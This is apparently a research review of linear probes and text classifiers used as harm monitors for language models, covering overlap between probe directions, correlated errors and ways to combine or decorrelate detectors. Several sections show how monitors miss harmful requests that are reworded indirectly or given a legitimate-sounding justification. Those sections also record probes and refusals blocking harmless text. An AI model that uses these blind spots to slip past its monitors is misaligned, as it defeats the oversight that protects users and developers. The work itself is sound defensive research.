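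To test the probes on unfamiliar data, the researchers combined all 55 with a maximum rule, which uses the highest of their probabilities. They used 100 harmful requests from HarmBench and 100 school mathematics problems from GSM8K. Accuracy averaged 0.65 across layers, compared with 0.50 for calling everything harmless. The drop from 0.90 for single probes can't be attributed to the unfamiliar data alone, because the probes were also combined. The middle layers did better than the average, and most of the errors were harmful requests that the combined probes missed.

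If 55 probes each wrongly flagged 10% of harmless texts independently, the maximum rule would flag 99.7% of them. The rule flagged few of the mathematics problems, so either the probes' errors overlapped heavily or these problems are too unlike harmful text to cause errors. Testing on harmless texts that more closely resemble harmful ones would help distinguish these explanations.

### What the dominant direction might be

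The effective rank of 1 is weaker evidence for a shared representation of harm than it looks, because Shah and colleagues did not subtract the average weight vector before the decomposition. The table shows how skipping this step affects the result for 55 invented weight vectors, each made of a shared part and a specific part as above.

| Shared part ÷ specific part | Cosine between two probes | Energy in top direction | Energy in top direction, average subtracted |
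|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 51% | 1.9% |
| 2 | 0.80 | 80% | 1.9% |
| 4.3 | 0.95 | 95% | 1.9% |

In the last row, one direction accounts for 95% of the energy, but after the average is subtracted, it takes 52 directions to reach 95%. An uncentred decomposition therefore shows that the shared part is large, but not what it represents or whether the rest distinguishes the harms.

Chance features of a reused harmless set would produce only the result in the first row, so they can't explain the 95% on their own. A systematic difference between CatQA questions and Alpaca instructions could explain it, whether they differ in harmfulness, topic or style.

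Other results from the study suggest that style plays a part. For several probes, Shah and colleagues listed the ten highest-scoring words in a set of web texts. The lists for weapons at layer 16 and data theft at layer 19 share nine words, including "Talal", "Halifax", "Fairfield" and "spokesman", which look like signs of news writing. The weapons probe also scored the word "weapons" at 0.92 in a sentence about a chef's kitchen knives. When the researchers grouped the weight vectors by similarity, the groups matched CatQA's own broader categories no better than chance. The adjusted Rand index, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, averaged 0.0003 and reached 0.072 at the best layer. So there is no sign that the probe for racial hate was closer to other hate probes than to the one for tax planning.

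*Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) found a similar effect from a shared baseline. The paper fine-tuned one base model into 24 versions, each with a different trait, and measured how each version's activations had shifted from the base model's on 50 neutral prompts. All 276 pairwise cosines between the 24 shift directions were positive, largely because of a common axis that reflected fine-tuning itself. Directions for traits with opposite behaviour were no more opposed than those for other pairs.

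Measurements on Olmo 3 7B, an open model with published training checkpoints, illustrate the concern about datasets. Directions for seven kinds of harm separate harmful prompts from Alpaca instructions with a high AUROC even near the start of training, when the model has learned almost nothing. Some of the similarities between the directions already appear at that point. When the harmless prompts are instead copies of the harmful ones with only the harmful content replaced, AUROC starts close to chance and mostly rises with training. In the trained model, the seven directions share a component but remain distinct. They do seem to have real structure, with violence, non-violent crime, financial crime and drug offences forming a fairly tight cluster and privacy violations further away.

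### Removing a direction and training again

Shah and colleagues also tested whether each kind of harm is represented by only one direction. They removed each probe's direction from the activations and trained a new probe on what was left. Average accuracy fell only from 0.90 to 0.87, and average AUROC from about 0.97 to 0.96. They concluded that each kind of harm may have a more complex representation than a single direction.

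A simpler explanation is that a probe trained on few examples points only roughly along the true difference between harmful and harmless activations. If the cosine between the probe and that difference is 0.8, removing the probe's direction leaves 60% of the difference, which a new probe can find. The new weight vectors again had an effective rank of 1 in every layer, at 84% of the energy, as would be expected if much of the same shared signal had survived.

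Llorente-Saguer ran a stricter version with 100 examples per class, removing the average difference itself. In four small instruction-tuned models, the new probe's average AUROC fell to 0.598 when the activations were maxima over the prompt's tokens, which left little signal. It fell to 0.780 when they came from the last token, which left a moderate amount. Neither study removed the direction shared by many harms and then checked whether probes for individual harms still worked. That test would matter most to a developer with several probes.

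Llorente-Saguer's results also show that two probes can detect the same harm even when their directions are far apart. Directions fitted to the token maxima and to the last token at the same layer were about 73° apart, but both detected harm well, with AUROCs between 0.91 and 0.99 even when each was applied to the kind of activation the other was fitted to.

### Directions built on matched prompts

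Matched pairs of prompts avoid much of the problem with datasets. For *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 pairs for each of CatQA's 11 broad categories. In one pair, the harmful prompt asks for a plan to grow cannabis at scale in a hidden indoor operation, and the harmless prompt asks the same about heirloom tomatoes. The researchers took the average difference between harmful and harmless prompts in each category, then subtracted the part that lay along a general harm direction built from pairs across all categories. The remainder, which they call the category residual, is perpendicular to the general harm direction.

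They then added each residual to a model's activations while it read a harmless instruction, and asked the model whether the request could cause harm. If the residual carried only the topic, the answer should have stayed "no". The residuals for hate and violence and for adult content often changed the answer to "yes". Those for child abuse, physical harm, illegal activity and privacy had smaller effects, and those for malware, fraud, economic harm, political campaigning and financial advice had little or none. The residuals ranked in much the same order by effect in all three models tested, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.97.

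This experiment is the best evidence here that models represent harm in general, because sentence form and broad topic are nearly the same within each pair. It also suggests that the overlap is uneven. A hate probe may detect a harm signal specific to hate, while a fraud probe may depend mostly on general harm plus the topic of fraud. However, the experiment tested the effects of changing activations and did not measure probe errors.

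Adding a vector perpendicular to a probe's direction at one layer can still move activations along that direction at later layers. When Park and colleagues added each residual at one layer, most moved the activations towards the general harm direction at later layers, and by more than random perpendicular vectors did. Steering with one probe's direction can therefore change the score of a perpendicular probe that reads a later layer.

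### Producing harm and refusing it

The studies so far concern how models represent harm in the text they read, but other work has found shared structure in how models produce harmful text. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for this structure in the model's weights. They estimated how much each weight contributes to harmful answers, then set the top contributors to zero, except those that also matter for ordinary tasks. Removing about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights greatly reduced harmful answers, even after the researchers had disabled the model's refusals.

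Weights identified from one type of harm also contributed to others. Orgad and colleagues used malware requests to identify a set of weights. After they removed those weights, the model produced much less hate speech and fewer instructions for physical harm. They excluded prompts that covered both the source and the test category, so overlapping examples don't explain the reduction.

This does not show that probes for different harms duplicate each other, because the weights important for producing harm were mostly different from those important for detecting it. The altered models could still largely recognise harmful requests and explain their dangers. A probe that reads a user's request depends on the model recognising harm, while one that reads the model's reply may pick up something closer to producing it.

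*Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026), which also concerns production, compared models that had become broadly harmful after fine-tuning on narrow data. It found a cosine of 0.81 between the harmful-behaviour directions of a model trained on legal data and one trained on security data.

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) built 11 refusal directions, for reasons that ranged from hate speech to questions too vague to answer. The cosine similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6. Most of the directions used the same pool of harmless prompts, which may have raised these figures, but the directions did cluster broadly by the reason for refusal. Steering along any of them had nearly the same effect on how often the model refused, so similar behaviour under steering doesn't show that two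 probes are interchangeable. Park and colleagues found that one direction can also affect related behaviours very differently. In Qwen2.5-7B, adding the hate residual raised judgements of harm by 60.6 percentage points but caused refusals only 1.0% of the time.

In 2025, Anthropic researchers introduced persona vectors, which are directions for character traits such as sycophancy. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) followed their method to build vectors for nine traits, and kept three (sycophantic, evil and dishonest) that were approximately linearly independent. Linear independence only requires that no vector is an exact combination of the others, so even three vectors with pairwise cosines of 0.9 can meet it. *PERSONA* (2026) reports strongly negative cosines between vectors for opposing traits, unlike the 24 fine-tuned versions above, whose opposites did not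 point in opposite directions. The difference may come from how the researchers built the vectors. Neither result shows how far harm probes overlap.

### Using other harms as negative examples

The most direct way to reduce cross-talk is to include texts about other harms among a probe's negative examples. A weapons probe then trains on fraud texts labelled "not weapons", so the training loss penalises any weight that raises the weapons score on them.

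In the simple model above, suppose half of each probe's negatives are harmless and half come from many other harms. Subtracting the average of the negatives removes half of the shared part g. If the shared and specific parts were equally long to begin with, the cosine between two probes falls from 0.5 to about 0.2. If all the negatives are other harms, g disappears entirely. The probe can then distinguish weapons from fraud, but it may confuse a request for a weapon with a museum's description of one.

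The part that the probe directions share may also allow a probe to respond to a harm it wasn't trained on, so removing it could widen coverage gaps. The labels must also mark a text that involves both weapons and fraud as positive for both probes, so someone has to label every text for every harm, as for a multi-label monitor.

Some combinations of traits may be nearly absent from the data, and adjusting the directions cannot make up for that gap. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) tried to separate warmth from sycophancy but found almost no training examples that were warm without being sycophantic, even though each example was meant to show only one trait.

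Graded labels may reduce the overlap between probe directions. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) fitted each direction to predict how strongly a text expressed a trait, and found little cross-talk between personality traits.

### Whitening the activations

Whitening rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction and no two directions covary. Cosine and correlation then agree for any two probes. Without whitening the data, a researcher can get the same comparison for two average differences d₁ and d₂ from the whitened cosine:

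d₁ᵀΣ⁻¹d₂ / √(d₁ᵀΣ⁻¹d₁ · d₂ᵀΣ⁻¹d₂)

If harmful and harmless activations follow normal distributions with the same covariance Σ, the best linear probe for a harm has weights Σ⁻¹d, where d is the difference between the two means. The correlation between the scores of two such probes equals the whitened cosine of their d vectors. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) uses this measure to remove trivial correlations between two directions. Its values range from +0.47 at the first layer to −0.23 at layer 30, so overlap at one layer is a poor guide to overlap at another.

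Whitening can also change what a probe learns. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) shows that ordinary training favours directions in which activations vary a lot. Training usually penalises large weights, and a high-variance feature needs only a small weight to move the score. If one feature has 25 times the variance of another, using it to move the score by the same amount incurs a twenty-fifth of the penalty. Several probes trained on similar data may therefore all rely on the same high-variance but irrelevant feature.

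In a simulation with 1,000 examples, Holstege and colleagues made an irrelevant feature agree with the label in 90% of the training data but only half of the test data. Ordinary probes relied on the feature and did badly on the test. With whitening, probes were almost perfectly accurate when there were fewer noise coordinates than examples, and still much more accurate than ordinary probes when there were more. Whitening needed the other 10% of the training data, where the feature disagreed with the label. If every harmful text is a CatQA question and every harmless one is an Alpaca instruction, the training data contains no such cases.

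Whitening's main drawback is that it amplifies noise. *Concepts Whisper* (2026) reports that concepts tend to lie in directions of low variance, so whitening can amplify them, but it also amplifies everything else in those directions. The covariance matrix Σ is also hard to estimate. For activations with 4,096 coordinates, it has about 8.4 million distinct entries, too many to determine from a few hundred texts. Holstege and colleagues therefore adjust the estimated variances before whitening.

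The angle between two probes may also depend on how much data each was trained on. In image models, *Probing the Probes* (2025) found that classifier weights trained on 10 examples were almost identical to a simpler direction, which describes how activations change when a concept is present. With 50 examples, the two differed.

### Making the directions perpendicular

Orthogonalisation makes the probes' weight vectors perpendicular. The simplest method keeps w₁ unchanged and removes w₂'s component along w₁. The result depends on which probe comes first, because that probe keeps the whole shared part and the other loses it.

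Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, avoid choosing an order. Working with image models, they found that separately trained directions for "beard" and "necktie" overlapped because the two often appear in the same photographs. They added a penalty to the training loss:

α‖CCᵀ − I‖²

Each row of C is one concept's direction. If the rows have length 1, the entries of CCᵀ are the cosines between those directions. The penalty is zero when all the directions are perpendicular. AUROC fell only slightly when the researchers made the directions almost perpendicular, but they warn that a very large α would probably produce random perpendicular directions that detect nothing. Developers can also set a stronger penalty for chosen pairs, such as fraud and phishing, and leave the other probes mostly unchanged.

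Probes with perpendicular directions can still have correlated scores, as in the first example in this section, where the weapons probe reads the first coordinate and the fraud probe reads the second. A developer could remove that correlation by subtracting 0.6 times the weapons score from the fraud score. The table gives the fraud probe's recall before and after this subtraction, at a 1% false-positive rate and assuming normally distributed scores.

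| Effect of fraud on the activations | Recall before | Recall after |
|---|---|---|
| Raises both coordinates by 3 | 75% | 20% |
| Raises only the second by 3 | 75% | 92% |

If fraud raises both coordinates, the subtraction removes much of the evidence for it, but if fraud raises only the second, the subtraction removes noise and improves recall. The results of Park and colleagues suggest that removing general harm from both a fraud probe and a hate probe would weaken the fraud probe more.

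Steering experiments show a similar tradeoff. In *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025), making the personality directions strictly perpendicular reduced their overlap but also made steering much less effective.

Under the OR rule, lower correlation can be a drawback. If orthogonalisation spreads the probes' false alarms over more conversations, the overall false-positive rate rises even though each probe's own rate stays the same.

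## Experiments on whether detectors make the same mistakes

The angle between two probes is only indirect evidence about their errors. A more direct test is to run both on the same labelled texts and count how often they are wrong together. Such counts can answer three questions:

- Do probes for different harms raise false alarms on the same harmless texts?
- Do detectors for the same harm miss the same harmful texts?
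- Does a probe err on the same texts as another kind of monitor, such as a text classifier or the model's own refusals?

Most published experiments compare detectors for the same trait, so the evidence on probes for different harms is largely indirect.

### Two models judging the same claims

Gorbett and colleagues measured how often probes on two different models label the same false claim as true, which counts as a false alarm. They trained linear probes to detect whether a claim is true on each of 15 open models from five families, with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. They used five datasets that include simple facts, common misconceptions and film reviews, and compared the models in pairs on each dataset, which gave 498 combinations.

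The probes' errors were positively correlated in 100% of cases for mass-mean probes, whose weights are the difference between the average activations on true and false claims, and in 89% of cases for probes fitted by logistic regression.

The researchers compared the probes with the models' own yes-or-no answers. Because the models answered "yes" too readily, the researchers adjusted the threshold until both methods accepted the same number of claims. The table shows the share of false claims that both models in a pair accepted, split into the overlap expected by chance and the extra overlap from correlated errors.

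| Detector | Both wrong | Expected by chance | Extra from correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers, matched to mass-mean probes | 13.3% | 9.3% | 4.0% |
| Mass-mean probes | 9.1% | 5.4% | 3.7% |
| Answers, matched to logistic probes | 14.5% | 10.5% | 4.0% |
| Logistic probes | 8.8% | 4.6% | 4.2% |

The probes shared fewer errors than the models because each probe was more accurate, while the part of the overlap due to correlation hardly changed. Some of that accuracy came from training on labelled examples, which the models did not have.

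Pairing models from different families helped little. With mass-mean probes, the error correlation averaged 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for two from different families, but the share of false claims that both accepted only fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With logistic probes, that share rose slightly. It ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so a developer learns far more from measuring a pair than from knowing who built the models.

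Shared training examples weren't the main cause either. When Gorbett and colleagues trained the two probes in each pair on separate halves of the data, the error correlation fell by 0.043 for logistic probes and stayed about the same for mass-mean probes. But both halves came from the same dataset, so any flaw in it would still have affected both probes.

The study also tested a way to find shared errors without labels. If two detectors each accept both the claim that 61 is below 72 and the claim that 61 is above 72, they share an error, because one of the claims must be false. On three datasets, this check exposed at least 71% of the errors shared by the models' unadjusted answers, but only 5% to 39% of those shared by probes. The probes often accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, which the check can't detect because the two answers are consistent. The check also can't be applied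 directly to harm probes, because a request for help with fraud has no logical opposite.

These results don't establish how much errors overlap among probes for different harms on one model, because each pair of probes read two different models and all the probes detected the same trait. Reading the same activations could increase the overlap, while detecting different traits could reduce it.

The error rates were also far too high for a monitor, with mass-mean probes classifying roughly a fifth of the false claims as true. The average correlation between these probes' errors was 0.28. If the scores are jointly normal, that correlation would fall to about 0.11 at a 1% false-positive rate.

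### Harmless text that sounds harmful

Probes for different harms could still raise false alarms on the same texts if they all react to alarming language. Suppose that 2% of harmless conversations sound harmful, and that each of ten probes flags 40% of these and 0.2% of the rest. Each probe then flags about 1% of harmless conversations. Even if the probes' errors are independent within each group, the false alarms of any two probes have a correlation of 0.31. Together the ten probes flag 3.9% of harmless conversations, compared with 9.6% if their false alarms were independent across all harmless conversations.

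If each probe instead flags a separate 2% of conversations, the ten together flag 9.8%. The total therefore depends on whether a text that sounds like a weapons request also triggers the fraud probe.

Real probes react strongly to such text. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* trained one probe for harmful requests on each of four models. The training set, XSTest, pairs harmless questions such as "How can I kill a Python process?" with harmful ones that use the same words. The paper then tested the probes on OR-Bench, a separate benchmark of harmful prompts and harmless ones that sound harmful, and on ordinary Alpaca instructions.

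| Test prompts | Share flagged, across four models |
|---|---|
| Harmful (OR-Bench) | 59–81% |
| Harmless but harmful-sounding (OR-Bench) | 29–42% |
| Ordinary instructions (Alpaca) | 0–3% |

A developer who tested only on ordinary instructions would have seen almost no false alarms. Training on harmless questions with alarming words did not prevent false alarms on OR-Bench, whose harmless prompts are constructed differently. Some of the flagged prompts may really be harmful, because the benchmark's own moderation process produced the labels.

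Specialist vocabulary causes similar errors in long conversations. A biologist's questions can contain the same terms as a request for a biological weapon, and a probe that relies on its highest-scoring tokens may raise an alarm because of a single term. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method that discourages this. The method averages the probe's scores over windows of 16 tokens, then trains on the mean of the eight highest averages. For harmless texts, it also penalizes uneven scores among the suspicious windows.

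At a 1% false-positive rate, recall was 35.55% higher in relative terms than with strong earlier probes for live monitoring. However, the windows overlap, so one high-scoring token raises the scores of 16 windows, and the top eight can still all depend on one word. He and colleagues also report that performance still deteriorates in long professional conversations full of technical terms. A sustained discussion of toxins could therefore set off several probes at once, even if each probe ignores isolated words.

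### Harmful text that sounds harmless

Detectors that rely on alarming language will also miss harmful requests that avoid it. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, tested this with 647 harmful requests, each written in indirect, direct and blunt versions. In one example, a demand for a plan to rob an old woman becomes a question about a character in a story. The model, Gemma-4-31B, answered 12 of the blunt requests and 340 of the indirect ones.

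Karne ran seven monitors on the same requests. Four were text classifiers, two were probes, and one was Latent Guard, which compares a prompt's activations with the averages for harmful and harmless prompts. Each had a threshold that flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations. All seven caught fewer requests when the wording was softer. The linear probe flagged 94% of the blunt requests but 43% of the indirect ones.

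In 15 of the 21 pairs of monitors, both monitors missed the same requests more often than expected by chance. The table shows how this overlap affects combined monitors on the 344 requests that the model refused when they were worded bluntly but answered when they were worded more softly.

| Monitors | Overall false-positive rate | Requests missed, of 344 |
|---|---|---|
| Best single monitor | 1% | 153 |
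| Same monitor, looser threshold | 1.8% | 116 |
| Best pair, OR rule | 1.8% | 108 |
| Best pair, average of scores | 1% | 133 |
| All seven together | 1% | 184 |

Under the OR rule, the best pair caught only eight more requests than the best single monitor at the same false-positive rate. The pair's combined false-positive rate of 1.8% implies that the two monitors shared only about a fifth of their false alarms. The second monitor therefore added mostly new false alarms but repeated most of the first monitor's detections. Averaging the scores beat the best single monitor for only one of the 21 pairs.

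Karne found evidence that wording itself causes these misses. For one text classifier, Karne computed the average difference in activations between blunt and indirect versions of requests. Adding this difference to the classifier's activations on indirect requests that had been answered, without changing the text, raised the share it flagged from 26% to 100%. Using the difference computed from *harmless* prompts instead raised the share to 96%. The experiment covered only one classifier, but it shows that blunt wording alone can trigger an alarm.

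One remedy for false alarms is to train on hard negatives, harmless examples that closely resemble harmful ones. XSTest contains harmless prompts with alarming words. Karne fine-tuned the same classifier on several training sets and measured its recall on indirect requests that the model had answered, at a 1% false-positive rate on WildChat.

| Training data | Recall | False-positive rate on XSTest |
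|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 24% | 0.4% |
| Harmful requests in original wording | 42% | 13.7% |
| The same, plus hard negatives from OR-Bench | 4% | 9.6% |
| Harmful and harmless requests in all three wordings | 89% | 9.4% |
| The same, plus harmless requests with alarming words and a penalty for changing scores on harmless text | 88% | 4.8% |

The OR-Bench prompts are mostly indirect, so the classifier learned to treat indirect wording as a sign of safety. Hard negatives worked much better when harmful and harmless examples covered the same styles. Karne did not repeat this training with probes, but ten probes trained on the same badly matched hard negatives may all miss the same style of request.

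### Probes compared with text classifiers

In 2024, *Activation Monitoring* found that the errors of probes and text classifiers were uncorrelated and recommended combining the two. Karne's results suggest that this doesn't always hold. Of the 21 pairs, 15 missed the same requests more often than chance would predict. Twelve of the 21 combine a text classifier with a monitor that reads activations, so at least six of the 15 must be mixed pairs.

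Both findings can be right, because the correlation between detectors' errors depends on the test set. Two detectors with unrelated errors on ordinary requests may both fail when someone softens the wording. A developer who relies on a text classifier to catch what a probe misses should therefore test the pair on reworded requests.

Other studies compare the accuracy of probes and text classifiers but don't count shared errors, and two equally accurate detectors can still fail on different prompts. On XSTest, the probes in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* had AUROCs 0.15 to 0.20 higher than a simple classifier based on short sequences of characters. On OR-Bench, the advantage ranged from 0.03 to 0.20, so for some models the probe did only slightly better than a classifier that uses the wording alone.

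### Probes compared with the model's own refusals

A probe is most useful when it catches harmful requests that the model would answer. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, treated refusal as a detector and compared it with 38 ways of reading activations in 15 models. They used 1,712 harmful and 536 harmless prompts, reworded so that many harmful ones sounded harmless and vice versa. They set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged the same share of harmless prompts as the model refused, typically 4.5%.

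| Detector | Harmful prompts caught (median of 15 models) |
|---|---|
| Model's own refusals | 32.1% |
| Linear probe at the end of the request | 31.5% |
| Text classifier trained on the same examples | 32.7% |
| Llama Guard 3, a separately trained text classifier | 39.5% |
| Latent Guard just before the reply | 43.9% |

Latent Guard did best when it read the last token before the reply, but its score there mostly tracked the model's decision to refuse. The researchers tested this with prompts that one model refused and another answered. Just before the reply, each model's score tended to follow that model's own refusals, whereas scores that measured only the harmfulness of the request would have ranked the prompts the same way for both models. Scores read at the end of the request followed refusals much less.

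Part of Latent Guard's advantage also came from the researchers identifying refusals by searching for standard phrases. Of 135 sampled replies to harmful prompts that this search counted as answers, only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or sanitised answers, or refusals in different words.

Persuasive framing produced many shared misses. The test set had 750 harmful requests with a legitimate-sounding justification, such as preventing fraud. Three models that the researchers examined closely each answered between 366 and 568 of these requests without either Llama Guard 3 or Latent Guard flagging them, regardless of where Latent Guard read the activations.

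False alarms depended on where a detector read the activations. One harmless prompt used the word "murder" in asking for synonyms of "happy" for an essay. Llama-3-8B answered it, and Latent Guard raised an alarm only at the end of the request. Gemma-3-12B refused it, and Latent Guard raised an alarm only just before the reply. The errors of two probes on the same model may therefore be less correlated if the probes read different tokens. However, a probe that raises an alarm whenever the model refuses would be a poor check on those refusals.

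More training moved the false alarms to another kind of text. A linear probe trained on 2,000 examples of each class could be much less sensitive to alarming words than the models' refusals were. But with its threshold set on prompts containing such words, it flagged 59% of harmless prompts written in the style of jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into dropping its restrictions. The models refused only 4% of these harmless prompts. If developers train several probes on the same kind of hard negatives, the probes could all have this weakness.

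### Thresholds on new data

Detectors can also share a calibration error, even when their false alarms fall on different texts. When Karne applied the WildChat thresholds to harmless prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, another collection of real conversations, each of the seven monitors flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of them instead of 1%. If ten independent probes each flagged 2.8% of harmless prompts instead of 1%, the share flagged by at least one probe would rise from 9.6% to about 25%.

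The shift can be much larger for harmless text that sounds harmful. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, set a probe's threshold to flag 1% of 805 general instructions, then tested it on 100 harmless prompts written as counterparts to harmful ones. With this probe as the only safeguard, 26% of the prompts got no answer, compared with 8% with no safeguard. The probe must therefore have blocked at least 18% of them.

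Thresholds can also be too strict when applied to a different dataset. At thresholds where the four probes trained on XSTest caught 90% of its harmful prompts, they caught only 19% to 34% of the harmful prompts in OR-Bench, which received lower scores. A developer who adds a probe for a new harm therefore can't assume that a threshold set on the probe's training data will give the intended false-positive rate or recall on live traffic.

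### Joint false alarms across different harms

No published table seems to show joint false alarms for probes that detect different harms on the same model. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* has a suitable set of 55 probes but reports accuracy and AUROC for each one separately.

The closest measurement comes from Alotaibi and Ahmed, who placed seven safeguards around the model Vicuna-7B. Two were probes for general harm at different layers, and the others included a text classifier and a system prompt that encourages refusal. They ran each safeguard separately on 100 harmless prompts. For 60% of the prompts, at least one safeguard prevented an answer, compared with the 81% expected if the safeguards had erred independently.

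Much of this overlap comes from the model, because the 8% of prompts that it refuses without any safeguard count as false alarms for all seven safeguards. If the safeguards shared those refusals and were otherwise independent, the total would be about 68%. The 95% confidence interval for the measured total is 50% to 69%, so the safeguards' own false alarms may overlap no more than expected by chance. On 400 harmful-sounding prompts from OR-Bench, the same calculation gives about 92%, close to the measured 90%.

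With all seven safeguards running together, 83 of the 100 prompts got no answer, including 23 that no safeguard had stopped when run alone. Two of the safeguards change the model's input, so they can cause new refusals and alter the activations the probes read. Probes that only observe can't do either, but probes that trigger steering could.

A direct test would run probes for several harms on the same harmless conversations and count how often two probes flag the same one. The table shows invented results for 10,000 conversations, with each probe's threshold set so that it flags 100 of them. If the probes' errors were independent, any two probes would share one false alarm on average.

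| Pair of probes | Joint alarms | 95% interval | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and phishing | 31 | 21–44 | 0.30 |
| Fraud and weapons | 8 | 3–16 | 0.07 |
| Weapons and hate | 1 | 0–6 | 0.00 |

The sample has to be large because joint alarms are rare. With 1,000 conversations, a correlation of 0.3 would produce about three joint alarms, and the 95% interval for the correlation would run from about 0.05 to 0.9. Ten probes form 45 pairs, so about two of the 95% intervals would miss the true value by chance. If some users contribute many conversations, the researcher should calculate the intervals by resampling users, since one person's conversations tend to resemble each other.

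The developer should set the thresholds on a separate sample and save the scores as well as the alarms, so that anyone can repeat the count at other thresholds. The table should also give the number of conversations that at least one probe flags, because readers can't calculate it from the pairwise counts.

Experiments should report false alarms on ordinary traffic separately from those on harmful-sounding texts, because pooling the two can create a correlation between probes' errors that neither set has alone. The harmful-sounding texts should cover each type of harm, to show whether, for example, a bank's training material on fraud triggers only the fraud probe or also the weapons probe. Recording the model's refusals and a text classifier's alarms on the same conversations would show how much they overlap with the probes' false alarms.

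The same count on harmful conversations would measure shared misses, but researchers would have to label each conversation for every type of harm. Otherwise, when the fraud probe doesn't flag a weapons request, they can't tell whether it missed fraud or correctly found none.

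## Comparisons of one joint monitor, separate probes and logical rules

A developer who wants to detect several harms can train a separate probe for each one, train one multi-label monitor for all of them, or detect simpler elements and combine these with logical rules. The choice affects how many labels the developer needs and how much has to change when they add a new harm, and it can affect how many harmless conversations the system flags. With linear probes and complete labels, however, joint and separate training produce the same probes.

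### Training each design

With independent probes, each trait k has its own score, s_k = w_k·h + b_k, and its own cross-entropy loss:

ℓ_k = −y_k log σ(s_k) − (1 − y_k) log(1 − σ(s_k))

Here y_k is 1 if the text has the trait and 0 if it doesn't. *Classifier Chains* (2019) reviews multi-label learning, in which one example can have several labels at once. It calls training a separate classifier for each label binary relevance and describes it as a typical baseline. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* uses this approach for its 55 probes.

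A multi-label monitor with a shared body turns the activations into a hidden layer, z = ReLU(Uh + c), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each trait has its own output, s_k = v_k·z + b_k. Training minimises the sum of the same binary losses, but every trait's loss changes the shared weights U. Each score passes through its own sigmoid σ, so one text can get a high probability for both fraud and threats.

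A softmax calculates each output's probability as e^(s_k) divided by the sum of e^(s_j) over all outputs, so the probabilities add up to 1 and a higher score for one output lowers the probabilities of the others. This suits problems with exactly one right answer, such as identifying the language of a text. The table shows an example with outputs for fraud, threats and neither.

| Text | Scores (fraud, threat, neither) | Sigmoid (fraud, threat) | Softmax (fraud, threat) |
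|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud only | 4, −4, 0 | 98%, 2% | 98%, 0% |
| Fraud and a threat | 4, 4, 0 | 98%, 98% | 50%, 50% |

At a threshold of 90%, the softmax monitor flags the text with one harm but misses the text with two. If it has no output for "neither", it must also divide 100% between the harms when the text is harmless, such as a soup recipe.

### Why joint training does not change linear probes

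Suppose a developer trains all the linear probes together on n texts, with labels for every trait and a penalty on large weights. The total loss is

L = Σ_k [ (1/n) Σ_i ℓ_k(i) + λ‖w_k‖² ]

where ℓ_k(i) is the loss for trait k on text i. To see how training changes the fraud probe, take the gradient with respect to its weights:

(1/n) Σ_i (σ(s_fraud,i) − y_fraud,i) h_i + 2λ w_fraud

Each trait's loss doesn't include the weights or labels of the other traits. The activations h_i don't depend on them either, because the language model stays fixed. Minimising the sum of the losses is therefore the same as minimising each one separately. With the penalty, each loss has only one minimum, so both methods give the same weights.

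In practice, joint and separate training could give slightly different results because of training settings. A joint run might stop all the probes at the same step, or use one penalty strength where separate runs would choose one per trait, but the fraud probe still learns nothing from the weapons labels.

*Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (2025), by Tillman and Mossing of OpenAI, describes a setup close to the case in the proof. They fitted logistic regressions to activations from a version of ChatGPT-4o. Experts had labelled each of 2,610 passages for several kinds of restricted content, including harassment and violence. If trained on all of these labels, a joint linear monitor would have matched separate probes. But the researchers balanced positive and negative examples for each category, so the categories had different training sets.

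Any real gain from joint training must therefore come from shared layers, extra data or a constraint that links the probes. The penalty that pushes probe directions to be perpendicular links them because it multiplies different probes' weights together. Using fraud texts as negatives for the weapons probe adds data, but a developer can do that with separate probes too.

### When links between traits help

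Joint prediction of two labels isn't necessarily more accurate than separate prediction just because the labels are correlated across the dataset. *Classifier Chain Networks for Multi-Label Classification* (2024) cites earlier work showing that methods which model links between labels can beat binary relevance, which predicts each label separately, only if the labels are conditionally dependent. This means that one label still carries information about the other after the classifier has taken the text into account. Phishing is usually also fraud, but if a request plainly asks for a phishing email, the fraud label adds nothing to what the phishing probe can get from the text.

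When a request is ambiguous, whether it involves one harm can still depend on whether it involves another. Suppose a request has a 40% chance of being about fraud and a 40% chance of being about threats. If the two readings exclude each other, the request has an 80% chance of being harmful. If they always occur together, the chance is 40%. Two perfectly calibrated probes give 40% each in both cases, so neither raises an alarm at a 50% threshold. An extra output trained on "at least one of the listed harms" could tell the cases apart.

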